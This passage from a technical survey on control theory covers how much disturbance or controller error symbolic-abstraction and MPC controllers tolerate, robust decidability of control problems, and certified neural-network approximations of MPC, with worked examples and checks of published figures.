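Suppose a disturbance displaces the state at the end of every period. The margin of a cell and an input is the distance from the calculated next states to the edge of the set they must land in. For plain safety, that set is the one that remains at the end of the search. In the example, the input −1.5 takes the upper cell to states between −0.75 and 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.25. The input −1.2 is also safe, but it takes the cell to states between −0.6 and 0.9, which leaves a margin of only 0.1.

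Ait Si and colleagues prove that displacements below the margin for every pair leave the search unchanged. Their proof uses a second abstraction that includes the displacements. Its sets of next states are larger and it may have new transitions, but each predecessor calculation still returns the same pairs. Every round therefore has the same result, and the search ends with the same controller. Since the second abstraction covers the displaced system, the original controller is safe for that system too. Only the proof needs the second abstraction, so nobody has to build it.

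Their theorem requires the condition for all cells and inputs, including those the controller never uses. For safety alone, it is enough that the displacement stays below the margin of the inputs the controller actually applies. Every reading then lies in the final set, and the same argument covers the next period.

They also prove the converse for the search, which is that at least one predecessor calculation changes if the displacement exceeds the margin of any pair. The safety proof then fails, but the system may still be safe. In the small example, a displacement of 0.3 can carry the state from 0.75 to 1.05, where the controller found by the search has no input. A controller from a finer grid could still bring the state back.

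### Why a finer grid helps

Earlier, in *Symbolic Control*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2025) computed a different margin, which preserves every transition of the abstraction. It is the distance from the calculated next states to the edge of the cells they already touch. They call it free because the abstraction has it without any special design. The margin doesn't depend on the specification, so it holds for every controller designed with the abstraction. But smaller cells leave less space around the next states, so a more accurate abstraction tends to have a smaller margin.

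With cells of width 0.25, the search in the scalar example ends with the set from −1.25 to 1.25. From the cell between 0 and 0.25, the input 0 leads to states between 0 and 0.375. These touch the cells between −0.25 and 0.5, so the older margin is 0.125. The new margin is the distance to the edge of the final set, which is 0.875. The 2026 paper proves that the new margin is at least as large as the older one for every pair that the search keeps.

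Ait Si and colleagues compared the two on a double integrator, a body whose controller sets its acceleration. Its position had to stay between 0 and 6 and its velocity between −6 and 6, with accelerations between −1 and 1 and a sampling period of 0.5 s. The table gives the largest margin found anywhere in the abstraction, for five inputs.

| Number of cells | Margin that preserves the abstraction | Margin that preserves safety |
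|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.118 | 0.899 |
| 3,200 | 0.056 | 0.975 |
| 6,400 | 0.056 | 1.35 |
| 12,800 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

Including grids with three and ten inputs, the new margin was between 7 and 54 times as large as the older one.

These figures are maxima. The published margins range from 0.0 to 1.5, with the small ones near the edge of the safe set. A displacement of 1.5 is harmless in some states, but it may carry the system to a state that tolerates much less. No controller could keep undoing a velocity change of 1.5 at every reading, because full acceleration changes the velocity by only 0.5 in one period.

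If a replacement controller's held input differs from the original's by ε, the velocity at the next reading differs by 0.5ε and the position by 0.125ε. A cell with margin δ therefore tolerates input errors below 2δ. Where the margin is 1.5, this limit is 3, which is more than the whole range of inputs, so any input is safe for one period. The older margin of 0.031 tolerates an error of 0.06.

In a simulation, the controller chose the input with the largest margin at every reading. Starting at position 0.5 with velocity 1, the system stayed safe under the largest permitted displacements. With larger displacements, it left the controller's set of states after two steps.

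### One margin for all states, or one for each

The transfer theorem uses a single δ for all states, so the state with the smallest margin determines it. A separate margin for each state can certify replacements that fail under the worst-case margin. In the scalar example with cells of width 0.25, let the replacement be a small neural network that computes −1.5x and limits the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. An input error of ε moves the next reading by 0.5ε, so the tolerated error is again 2δ. The table lists the input with the largest margin for each cell on the positive side.

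| Cell | Input | Next states | Margin δ | Tolerated error | Largest error of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.225 to 0.15 | 1.025 | 2.05 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −1.5 | 0 to 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −1.5 | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 1.25 | −1.5 | 0.75 to 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

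The network's error is below the limit in every cell, so the network is safe. With the worst-case margin, the limit would be 0.25 everywhere, and no continuous controller could meet it. Such a controller has to apply about −1.5 near the upper edge and 1.5 near the lower one, so somewhere in between it applies −0.5, which is at least 0.5 away from every input on the list. A denser list of inputs would make the worst-case test easier to pass, but the abstraction would take longer to compute.

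Other methods set the margin before the search and build it into the abstraction. Jun Liu and Necmiye Ozay introduced such fixed margins in 2014 to allow for measurement errors, delays and inaccurate models. The margins enlarge the cells, which adds transitions, and the controller must handle all of these transitions. If the margin is too large, the search finds no controller.

In *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, Li, Liu and Ozay (2015) let the margin vary from cell to cell. They tested this on a cruise control that had to bring a car's speed to between 22 and 24 m/s and keep it there, despite delays of up to 0.01 s and measurement errors of up to 0.1 m/s. Without a margin, the search produced a controller that let the speed leave the target range. It found no controller with fixed margins, but with varying margins it found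 one that worked in simulation. Varying the margins also reduced the number of transitions for one input at 21.4 m/s from 30 to 20.

The varying margin can explain little of this difference. With the published equation, the speed can drift during the delay by at most 0.0166 m/s at 20 m/s and 0.0174 m/s at 30 m/s, both well below the grid spacing of 0.1 m/s. Most of the gain probably comes from the paper's other change, calculating the reachable states separately around each cell instead of using one bound for the whole system. In a pendulum example, this reduced the number of possible next cells for one state and input from 49 to 4. Ait Si and colleagues show that a tighter calculation of the next states also gives a tighter margin when the margin is computed after the search.

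### Reaching, staying and returning

Some specifications require progress towards a target, and the margin must also protect that progress. For reaching a target, the search starts with the target itself and works outwards in layers. Each round adds the cells from which some input leads entirely into the layers found in earlier rounds. The margin is the distance from the next states to the edge of those earlier layers.

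The margin for reaching a target can be far smaller than the margin for safety. Suppose the scalar system has to reach the range from −0.25 to 0.25. From the cell between 0.25 and 0.5, the input −1.2 leads to states between −0.225 and 0.15. The margin for reaching the target is therefore 0.025, compared with the safety margin of 1.025 in the table above. A displacement between these two values cannot make the system unsafe, but it can make the system miss the target at the next reading.

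Persistence means that the state eventually enters the target and stays there for good. At the centre of the layers is the largest part of the target in which the controller can hold the state forever, and there the margin is the same as for safety. In the outer layers, there are two cases:

- If an input leads to a lower layer, the margin is the distance to that layer's edge.
- If the state is already in the target and the input only keeps it within its present layer, the margin is the distance to the edge of the present layer.

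The state never moves to a higher layer, and every step from outside the target takes it to a lower one, so it can be outside the target only finitely many times.

Recurrence means that the state visits the target again and again. The search builds the layers repeatedly and, after each pass, discards the cells from which the state might reach the target once but not return. The margin covers the layers from all passes, because the proof keeps the entire search unchanged. The controller uses only the layers from the last pass, so it may tolerate a larger disturbance than the margin. Many other temporal requirements reduce to one of these four tasks if the model includes a small automaton that records progress.

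Ait Si and colleagues tested persistence and recurrence on a simulated wheeled robot in a square of side 10, with a sampling period of 1. The robot had to stay in one region for 100 steps, stay in a second for another 100, and then visit a third repeatedly, while avoiding two obstacles. Its lowest speed was 0.25, so it could not stop and had to circle to stay in a region. The abstraction had 720,000 cells and 15 inputs. The robot completed the task both without disturbances and with the largest ones that the margins permit.

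For the recurrence task alone, the margins ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, with an average of 0.079. These margins are in addition to the disturbance of up to 0.05 per period that the model already included. When the displacements exceeded the margin, the robot ended up in an obstacle. Building the abstraction took about two minutes, the search took two more, and constructing the controller took 78 seconds.

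All these margins apply only to the readings. The robot can move 1 unit between readings, and the obstacles are 1 unit wide, so its path can cut across an obstacle's corner even if every reading is safe. Liu's shrinkage would prevent this by adding about 0.53 units around each obstacle.

The robot's model also updates the position as if the heading stayed constant during each sampling period. A real robot that drives at full speed while turning at the full rate of 1 radian per period can end up 0.49 units from the predicted position. This is about six times the average margin, so the guarantee would not hold for such a robot without a more accurate model or a shorter period.

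### Gain and phase margins

In aviation, regulators often state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins. A gain margin is the range of factors by which the control signal can be multiplied without making the system unstable. A phase margin is the largest tolerable shift in the timing of an oscillating signal, measured as an angle. A system with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase both change slightly at the same time. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) therefore uses the disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes.

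The disk margin multiplies the signal by a complex number, whose size represents the gain and whose angle represents the phase. The number may lie anywhere in a disk described by a size α and a skew σ. The corresponding range of gains extends from

(2 − α(1 − σ))/(2 + α(1 + σ)) to (2 + α(1 − σ))/(2 − α(1 + σ)).

With α = 2/3 and σ = 0, the system remains stable when the signal is anywhere between half and twice its normal strength.

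Junnarkar and colleagues certify this margin for a neural network by separating its linear operations from its activation functions. The output of a ReLU or a hyperbolic tangent always lies between zero and its input, which gives a quadratic inequality. The limit α on the unknown change gives another. The margin is proved if a computer finds a quadratic measure of the state that cannot grow while both inequalities hold. During training, the method improves the network's reward and, whenever the certificate fails, moves the network back into the set of certified controllers.

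With σ = −1, the disk margin's guarantee covers any replacement controller whose input differs from the original's by less than a fraction α of the original input. Because this bound is relative, the replacement must apply no input wherever the original applies none, but a trained network usually outputs a small nonzero value there. A disk margin therefore does not give a fixed ε. It also guarantees stability rather than safety, so the state may leave the safe set before it returns to equilibrium.

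Conversely, when the inputs are bounded, it is simple to convert a tolerated controller error into a range of factors by which the input can be multiplied. In the two-car example with a margin rate of 1 and a period of 0.1 s, the tolerated controller error was 0.65 m/s² and the largest input was 3 m/s². The guarantee therefore still holds if the input is multiplied by any factor between 0.78 and 1.22.

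*Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that guarantee input-to-state safety (ISSf). It examines their gain margins, the range of factors by which the control input can be multiplied without losing safety. Each controller combines a nominal controller, which performs the task, with an override that corrects unsafe inputs. The override is optimal for a cost that penalises unsafe behaviour and departures from the nominal controller. Without disturbances, the gain margin depends on what happens at the edge of the safe set.

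| System without control | Nominal controller | Tolerated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Moves inwards | Pushes outwards | 1/2 to 1 |
| Moves outwards | Pushes inwards | 1 or more |
| Moves outwards | Pushes outwards | 1/2 or more |

A stronger override extends the range to all factors of 1/2 or more in every case, with or without disturbances, but it requires more control effort.

A gain margin does not bound ε either, because a trained network is not simply a multiple of the original controller. Lyu and colleagues point out that input-to-state safety covers errors added to the input, while a gain change multiplies the input, so a controller can have one kind of robustness without the other. When a replacement controller's ε is known, input-to-state safety is more useful because it bounds how far the error can push the state out of the safe set.

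Their gain margins also assume that the controller reacts continuously, and sampling can impose an upper limit where there was none. In the exact example with u = −3x and a safe set from −1 to 1, a continuous controller remains safe when its input is multiplied by any factor of 1/3 or more. With a sampling period of 0.405, the largest safe factor is 5/3. If the input is doubled, a state that starts at 1 leaves the safe set and reaches −1.5 by the next reading.

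## If no controller is found, is the sampling period to blame?

A search on a finite abstraction may find no controller because the task is impossible, the sampling period is too long, or the abstraction is too coarse, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

The scalar system ẋ = x + u provides an example of each. With cells of width 0.25, inputs between −1.5 and 1.5 and a period of 0.405, the earlier search kept only the states between −1.25 and 1.25, so it found no controller for a state that starts at 1.4 or 1.6. From 1.4, the strongest inward input leads to 1.35, so a safe controller exists, and the search missed it only because the grid was too coarse. From 1.6, the same input leads to 1.65. No grid or period would help there, because the state drifts outwards at a rate of 1.6 and the input can offset only 1.5. The period is the cause in the version with unlimited inputs and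 a safe set from −1 to 1, if the disturbance and the controller error add up to 1.5. At a period of 0.6, no controller that holds its input constant over each period can keep the state safe, but at 0.3 a suitable gain can.

Shortening the period and searching again can make matters worse. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that moves only a short way in one period may still be in the same cell at the next reading. The abstraction then has a transition from the cell to itself, and the search has to allow for a state that stays there forever, even if the real system always leaves. Every step also discards the state's exact position within its cell, so many short steps lose more information than a few long ones. But with long periods, the bounds on the next state widen until they touch an obstacle, and the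 controller can't change course in time.

Janssens and colleagues tested this on Liu's model of a car driving through a maze. The search found a controller at a period of 0.3 s but none at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 s. When the controller could choose among all four durations at each step, the guaranteed driving time fell from 138.6 to 97.2 s. The second task was to swing a frictionless pendulum from hanging to nearly upright. The search failed at each fixed period of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 s, but succeeded when the controller could mix them. A controller that reads the state every 0.1 s can imitate the mixed controller by repeating its inputs, so the failure at 0.1 s came from the abstraction and not from the sampling period.

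### Two possible answers

Liu proved in 2019 that a fine enough abstraction removes the ambiguity, apart from a gap that can be made as small as desired. The engineer chooses a sampling period, two disturbance rates w̄₁ < w̄₂ and a small distance β. A computer can then establish at least one of two statements:

- A controller with this period satisfies the specification under every disturbance of rate up to w̄₁. In this case the computer also constructs one.
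- No controller with this period satisfies a slightly stricter specification under every disturbance of rate up to w̄₂.

The stricter specification shrinks every region that the state must reach or stay in by β on each side. Liu calls this result robust decidability. It requires bounded sets of states and inputs, and a model f that is Lipschitz continuous on those sets. It covers safety and requirements about the order in which the state visits regions.

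Both statements can be true, for example if the best controller tolerates a rate between w̄₁ and w̄₂. The second also doesn't settle whether some controller works when there is no disturbance. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about completeness results for perturbed systems in general. This open question matters less to someone who plans to replace the controller, because a controller that can't tolerate a slight disturbance usually can't tolerate much error from a neural network either.

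### A model between two systems

Liu's proof constructs a finite abstraction that includes every move the system can make under the smaller disturbance rate w̄₁, and only moves it can make under the larger rate w̄₂. Liu calls this property robust completeness and had already proved it for discrete-time systems in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2017).

Any controller that the search finds for this abstraction also works under the smaller rate. If the search finds none, then no controller works under the larger rate, because such a controller could handle every move in the abstraction and the search would have found a controller.

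The abstraction needs extra transitions to allow for rounding and prediction errors. Each extra transition ends some distance away from where the undisturbed system would arrive, and the larger disturbance must be able to make up that distance within one step. Let η_x and η_u be the cell widths of the state and input grids, and let τ be the abstraction's time step. The construction works if

[ η_x(1 + e^{Lτ}) + (w̄₁/L + η_u)(e^{Lτ} − 1) + 2M(e^{Lτ} − Lτ − 1)/L ] · (L + 1/τ) < w̄₂.

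Each part has a separate cause:

- **η_x(1 + e^{Lτ})** comes from rounding states to the grid. The error at the start of the step grows by up to e^{Lτ}, and rounding the next state adds another.
- **η_u(e^{Lτ} − 1)** comes from rounding inputs, which changes the system's speed throughout the step.
- **(w̄₁/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1)** is the displacement that the smaller disturbance can cause in one step, by the growth bound from the first section.
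- **2M(e^{Lτ} − Lτ − 1)/L** comes from predicting the next state along a straight line. The factor of 2 is needed because the abstraction allows for this error in every direction, while the real path may bend the opposite way.
- **L + 1/τ** converts the total displacement into a disturbance rate that can produce it.

Short steps cause trouble because of the factor 1/τ. If the cells keep their width, the first term contributes about 2η_x/τ, which grows as the step gets shorter. Liu therefore shrinks the cells faster than the step by setting η_x = τ². The left-hand side then approaches w̄₁ as τ goes to zero, so the inequality can be met however close together the two rates are.

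The distance β has to cover what happens between readings. The proof uses the shrinkage (M + w̄)τ/2 twice, once to get from continuous time to the readings and once to get back, so

β ≥ (2M + w̄₁ + w̄₂)τ/2.

If the cells don't line up with the edges of the regions, β must be larger by η_x.

### What the car example costs

Liu's car has a position between 0 and 10 in each direction, any heading, and a wheel speed and steering angle between −1 and 1. Its constants are L = 1.2674 and M = 1.5574. With w̄₁ = 0 and both grid widths equal to τ², the formulas give these values:

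| | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the state grid | 0.042 | 0.57 |
| Contribution of the input grid | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| Contribution of the straight-line prediction | 0.041 | 0.54 |
| Smallest gap between the rates | 0.083 | 1.19 |
| Smallest β | 0.032 | 0.43 |
| State cells | 9.8 × 10¹² | 9.8 × 10⁶ |
| Input cells | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2,500 |

The text of Liu's paper gives a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.02 for a step of τ = 0.2, but these values do not follow from its formulas. Both fit a step of about 0.024 if β includes the shrinkage only once, so the printed 0.2 is probably a typo for 0.02. *Closing the Gap between Discrete Abstractions and Continuous Control*, Liu's 2021 extension of the theory, omits the example.

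At τ = 0.2, a negative answer means only that no controller can cope with a disturbance of rate 1.19, which can push the car backwards while it drives forwards at full speed. The stricter specification would also close every corridor narrower than 0.86. At τ = 0.02, a negative answer is informative, but the abstraction has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ cell-input pairs. At a billion pairs per second, a computer would need about 7,800 years to go through them once.

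Under this scaling, halving the gap multiplies the number of pairs by roughly a thousand. Changing the step without refining the grid doesn't help either. With state cells of width 0.04, the smallest gap is about 1.08, at a step of about 0.16, and that excludes the input grid's contribution.

The stated Lipschitz constant also accounts only for changes in the car's state. A change in the inputs can change the car's rate of motion by up to 4.98 times as much. With separate constants for state and input, the gap rises from 0.083 to 0.084 at τ = 0.02 and from 1.19 to 1.40 at τ = 0.2. The input grid still contributes little to the gap at the shorter step. Making it ten times coarser would cut the number of input cells from 25 million to 250,000 and raise the gap to only 0.103.

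Liu says the bounds are conservative and that any accurate calculation of the next states can replace the straight-line prediction. Ignoring the input grid, if the prediction were exact, a step of 0.2 would achieve the gap of 0.083 with about 3 billion state cells instead of 10 trillion. But β would still be 0.32, because it depends on how far the car can move between readings.

*A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) attributes the size of such abstractions to uniform grids based on a single Lipschitz constant for the whole system. Its algorithm instead uses the specification to guide the search, and it finishes in finite time with a completeness guarantee. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends the completeness theory to discrete-time systems with random disturbances.

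### Narrowing the gap

For some systems, a definite negative answer is possible without a stronger disturbance. Saoud and colleagues study monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance always leads to a larger next state. In car following, "larger" can mean closer to the leader and faster.

Two finite models share the same grid. The cautious model places the state at the most dangerous corner of its cell, and the optimistic model places it at the safest corner. A controller for the cautious model also works on the real system. If the optimistic model has no controller, neither does the real system. If only the optimistic model has one, the question stays open until a finer grid settles it.

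Their example has a sampling period of 0.5 s and a leader whose speed can range from 0 to 15 m/s. With 20 × 14 cells, the safe regions of the two models differ clearly. With 280 × 60 cells, the cautious model's region almost fills the largest safe region, which has an exact formula in this case. In the terms used here, the loss from the finer grid is no greater than the loss from a displacement of 0.5 m in gap and 0.5 m/s in speed per period. The published displacement for the coarse grid is 7 m and 7 m/s, but its cells are 3.5 m by about 1.1 m/s, for which the displacement formula gives only 4.6 m and 1.1 m/s.

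The method needs only 16,800 cells, but it applies to fewer systems and specifications. It does not apply to Liu's car in its usual coordinates, because the effect of the car's heading on its position changes sign as it turns. The results also cover only the states at the readings.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) covers systems without disturbances that must reach a target and avoid failure. Its algorithm calculates a lower and an upper bound on how well the best controller can do from each cell. A positive lower bound proves that the task is possible, and a negative upper bound proves that it is impossible. The algorithm then splits only the undecided cells. Proving impossibility requires a finite set of inputs, because the computer tests only finitely many and an untested one might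 succeed. Liu's inequality avoids this restriction by including the difference between tested and untested inputs in the gap.

Liu's 2021 paper also removes the gap between the disturbance rates for some positive answers. Suppose some path satisfies the stricter specification without disturbance, and the controller can steer the state between any two points of an open region around the path without leaving the region. Then the path can also be followed under some small disturbance, and a fine enough abstraction yields a controller. The proof doesn't specify in advance how fine the abstraction must be.

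### From one period to all periods

The step in Liu's inequality doesn't have to be the controller's sampling period. To study a controller with a period of 0.2, an engineer can use an abstraction with a step of 0.02 and require the controller to hold each input for ten steps. The gap is then 0.083 instead of 1.19, but the grid must be finer. Under the 2019 definition of an abstraction, the matching input could depend on the state, which doesn't suit a controller that has to hold its input while the state moves. Liu corrected this in 2021 by requiring the same matching input for all states, and the grid construction already meets this condition.

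A controller with a period of 0.1 s can repeat its inputs to act like one with a period of 0.2 s, 0.3 s or any other multiple. So if no controller works at 0.1 s, none works at those longer periods either, for the same disturbance rate and specification. To show that a long period is to blame, one must show that no controller at that period meets the stricter specification under the rate w̄₂, but that one at a shorter period does. A shorter-period controller that tolerates only w̄₁ is not enough, because a controller at the longer period might tolerate w̄₁ too.

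Liu also proves a version that covers infinitely many periods. Given a threshold τ*, the computer either constructs a controller for the smaller disturbance rate or shows that no controller with a period of τ* or more satisfies the stricter specification under the larger disturbance rate. The constructed controller may have a period shorter than τ*. In practice, τ* can be set to the sensor's shortest sampling period.

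By repeating inputs, the proof reduces all longer periods to those between τ*/2 and τ*. Each of these is close to a multiple of one very short period. Changing a period T by a small amount r means following the same path slightly faster or slower, and a disturbance of rate

|r|M/(T − |r|)

is enough to make up the difference. For the car, a mismatch of 0.0001 at a period of 0.02 uses up about 0.008 of the gap between the rates. The factor M is missing from the 2019 formula and appears in the 2021 version.

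The mismatch that the gap can cover shrinks to zero with the threshold, so this argument can't cover every possible period. In 2019 Liu left open whether any procedure could. The 2021 paper argues that no general procedure can be expected, because the simple system ẋ = u can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each configuration of the machine becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the controller moves the state from one number to the next. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts, so no procedure can decide every such control problem.

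This argument is only an outline and does not fully settle the question from 2019. The numbers get closer together near zero, so any fixed distance β eventually makes neighbouring configurations indistinguishable. The outline also leaves open what would stop a controller from moving the state straight to a number that represents a halted machine, since ẋ = u allows it to move the state anywhere.

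A related question is decidable for timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks. A fixed sampling rate can rule out some of the event sequences that such a machine produces in continuous time. Abdulla, Krcal and Yi (2010) proved in *Sampled Semantics of Timed Automata* that an algorithm can decide whether some rate preserves them all.

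## How is a margin set aside for a neural network that imitates a known controller?

An engineer who knows from the start that a neural network will replace the controller can choose the tolerated controller error ε first and design the controller around it. Most work of this kind uses model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the system to plan the next N inputs. The plan minimises an objective, such as the distance from a target, and keeps all predicted states and inputs within their limits. The controller applies only the first input, then plans again at the next reading.

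Computing a plan can take longer than the sampling period. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, simulated a chemical reactor with a sampling period of 0.1 s and plans that each covered 180 periods. Computing a plan took 0.71 s on average, so on that computer the controller could not have kept up with a real reactor. A neural network that imitated the controller took 3 ms.

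To obtain a guarantee for the network, Hertneck and colleagues designed the MPC controller to stay safe even if every control input is wrong by up to ε, and then checked that the network's error is below ε. The transfer theorem uses the same reasoning but relies on a margin that the original controller already has.

### Testing the error on random runs

The reactor had two state variables and an input range of width 2, and the MPC controller tolerated an error of 0.0051. Hertneck and colleagues computed the controller's input at 1.6 million states and trained the network on the results. They then simulated the network from random starting states. A run passed if the network's input stayed within ε of the MPC input at every reading until the state reached a small region where a simple controller could take over. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed, so about 45 failed.

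Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the pass rate in a random sample is likely to be from the true rate. For p independent runs and a confidence of 99%, the difference is at most

√(ln 200/(2p)),

which is 0.0087 here. With 99% confidence, the network is therefore safe from at least 99% of the starting states.

The inequality assumes that p is fixed in advance, whereas the published procedure adds runs until the test passes. This matters little here because a 1% failure rate among the starting states would produce about 350 failures, and only 45 occurred. An exact binomial calculation on the same data would support a success rate of about 99.8%.

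A failed run is not necessarily unsafe, because the MPC design may tolerate more than ε. But the 99% applies to starting states drawn evenly from the whole allowed region. If operators always start a reactor from the same few states, those states could belong to the remaining 1%. The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a real robot arm. Its test accounts for the network's error and the inaccuracy of the robot's model together, which makes it less conservative. Other researchers replaced the random test with a calculation that covers every state. Some use alternatives to neural networks, such as kernel interpolation, whose error has a known bound if the controller is smooth in a particular sense.

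Other methods do not rely on a small imitation error. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) builds a stability certificate for the network into its training. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) describes training without MPC data, by adjusting the network directly to lower the MPC cost in simulated runs. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists constraint satisfaction despite approximation errors among the field's research questions.

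### Leaving room in the plan

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives a version of the two-step method without a statistical test. It uses two Lipschitz constants for how the state changes between readings. L_{f,x} limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one period, and L_{f,u} limits how far a difference in input can move the next state. A network error of ε therefore moves the next state by at most L_{f,u}·ε, which the per-period margin δ has to cover.

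Over several periods these displacements add up and grow. Each period multiplies the existing deviation by up to L_{f,x} and adds up to L_{f,u}·ε, so after j periods the deviation is at most

r_j = L_{f,u}·ε·(L_{f,x}^j − 1)/(L_{f,x} − 1).

Under constraint tightening, the MPC controller must keep the predicted state j periods ahead inside its limits by a margin of at least r_j, which grows with j. It must also keep every planned input inside the input limits by a margin of ε, so that the input the network computes stays within them too.

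Because the margin grows along the plan, the controller can always find another plan. Suppose the network's error displaces the next state by L_{f,u}·ε. If the controller keeps the rest of its old plan, the state that was j + 1 periods ahead is now j periods ahead and has moved by at most L_{f,x}^j·L_{f,u}·ε. This bound equals r_{j+1} − r_j, so the state still has the required margin r_j.

The old plan is then one period too short. To extend it, the method requires every plan to end in a terminal region around the target, where a simple terminal controller can take over. This region contains the states whose terminal cost V is at most α_v. The displacement may push the end of the old plan out of the region, so the terminal controller must be able to return within one period from every state with V up to a larger value α. If L_v is a Lipschitz constant of V, this works when

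L_{f,u}·ε ≤ (α − α_v)/(L_v·L_{f,x}^{N−1}).

In a second example, a drone moves vertically, with a sampling period of 0.05 s and plans that cover 30 periods. The tolerated error is 3 N, a twentieth of the input range. With L_{f,x} = 1.05, the margin grows to 9.4 by the 29th predicted state and removes 31% of the allowed altitude range and 37% of the speed range. The error's true effect is smaller, since a constant error of 3 N changes the 1 kg drone's altitude by only about 3 m and its speed by 4.4 m/s in that time.

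This kind of tightening soon becomes unusable as plans get longer. At a growth of 11% per period, a plan of 180 periods would need more than a billion times the room for a single displacement. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that, for their reactor, an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would allow an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. They instead assumed that a feedback controller can bring neighbouring trajectories closer together, so that earlier errors shrink. Their tightening reaches about 27% of the allowed range at the end of the plan and would never exceed about half, however long the plan.

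### How many training points are enough?

The second step has to bound the network's error at every state, including those between the training points. Let ε_D be the largest error on the training data, and let L_MPC and L_NN be Lipschitz constants of the MPC controller and the network. At a distance s from the nearest training point, the MPC input has changed by at most L_MPC·s and the network's input by at most L_NN·s. The error is therefore at most ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)s, and it stays below ε if every state has a training point within

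s = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) proved this bound for controllers with one Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere. They also proposed training the network to match the MPC controller's slope as well as its control inputs. In a pendulum example with 350 training points, this reduced the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208 and its largest training error from 3.2 to 1.8.

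Even so, 350 points were far too few for a guarantee. On a regular grid of that size, some states are about 0.2 away from the nearest point. Even if L_MPC is ignored, the formula guarantees only that the better network's torque is within about 43 N·m of the MPC torque. By comparison, gravity exerts a torque of at most 9.8 N·m on this pendulum. In simulation, both networks brought the pendulum upright but violated the constraints on the way.

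The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table uses the spacing s = 0.0060 from the four-dimensional reactor example of 2026 and assumes that every variable has a range of 0.4. It also gives the time needed to compute the MPC inputs at 20.7 ms each, the average in that example.

| State variables | Points on a regular grid | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,304 | 48 seconds |
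| 4 | 20 million | 5 days |
| 6 | 300 billion | 200 years |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 million years |

In the four-dimensional case, halving the permitted difference ε − ε_D would multiply the number of points by 16. The extra points would not slow the finished network, because its computing time depends only on its size.

### The reactor test

In the reactor, substances A and B form C, which then turns into D. The state is the four concentrations, and the controller sets the concentration of A in the feed. Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units each.

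| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampling period τ | 0.5 min |
| Length of the plan | 10 periods |
| Tolerated error ε | 0.05, or 10% of the input range |
| Other disturbance per period | 0.001 |
| L_{f,x} and L_{f,u} | 1.11 and 0.05 |
| L_MPC and L_NN | 3.15 and 3.5 |
| Planned training error ε_D | 0.01 |
| Spacing s | 0.0060 |
| Training points | 6,417,883 |
| Largest error on the training points | 0.0014 |
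| Largest error in the test runs | 0.00086 |
| Average computing time, MPC | 20.73 ms |
| Average computing time, network | 0.59 ms |

The training set is smaller than in the previous table because the MPC controller can find a plan for only about a third of the states on the grid. By the ninth predicted state, the tightening removes a quarter of each concentration's allowed range. The test consisted of 100 runs of 160 periods each. None broke a constraint, including those that started near the edge of the allowed region.

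With the training error achieved, the formula guarantees an error below 0.041. The largest error in the test runs was 48 times smaller, so most of the 6.4 million points were needed for the proof rather than to make the network accurate.

The network was 35 times as fast as the MPC controller, but the extra speed was unnecessary for this reactor because the slowest MPC calculation took 86 ms and the sampling period is 30 seconds. The speed mattered in the drone example, where the slowest MPC calculation took 214 ms, more than four times the sampling period, and the network took at most 2 ms.

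The published reactor design does not seem to meet the terminal condition. Suppose only the concentration of D differs from its target. The feed of A hardly affects D within half a minute, so the difference shrinks by 9.5% and the terminal cost by about 18%, whatever the controller does. The published terminal region has α_v = 0.10, so α can be at most about 0.124. With L_v ≈ 12.9 over the allowed states, the condition permits a displacement of at most 0.0007 per period, but the network's error can cause 0.0025 and the other disturbance 0.001, for a total of 0.0035. Computing L_v only over the states with V ≤ α raises the limit to 0.0032, which is still too low. The theorem therefore does not prove that the design is safe. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, however, so the design may well be safe, as the runs suggest.

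### Which constants are proved?

An upper bound on L_NN is easy to prove. Each layer multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most a number that depends on the layer's weights and activation function, and the product of these numbers bounds L_NN. Alsmeier and colleagues enforce the limit of 3.5 during training by scaling down all the weights whenever the product exceeds it.

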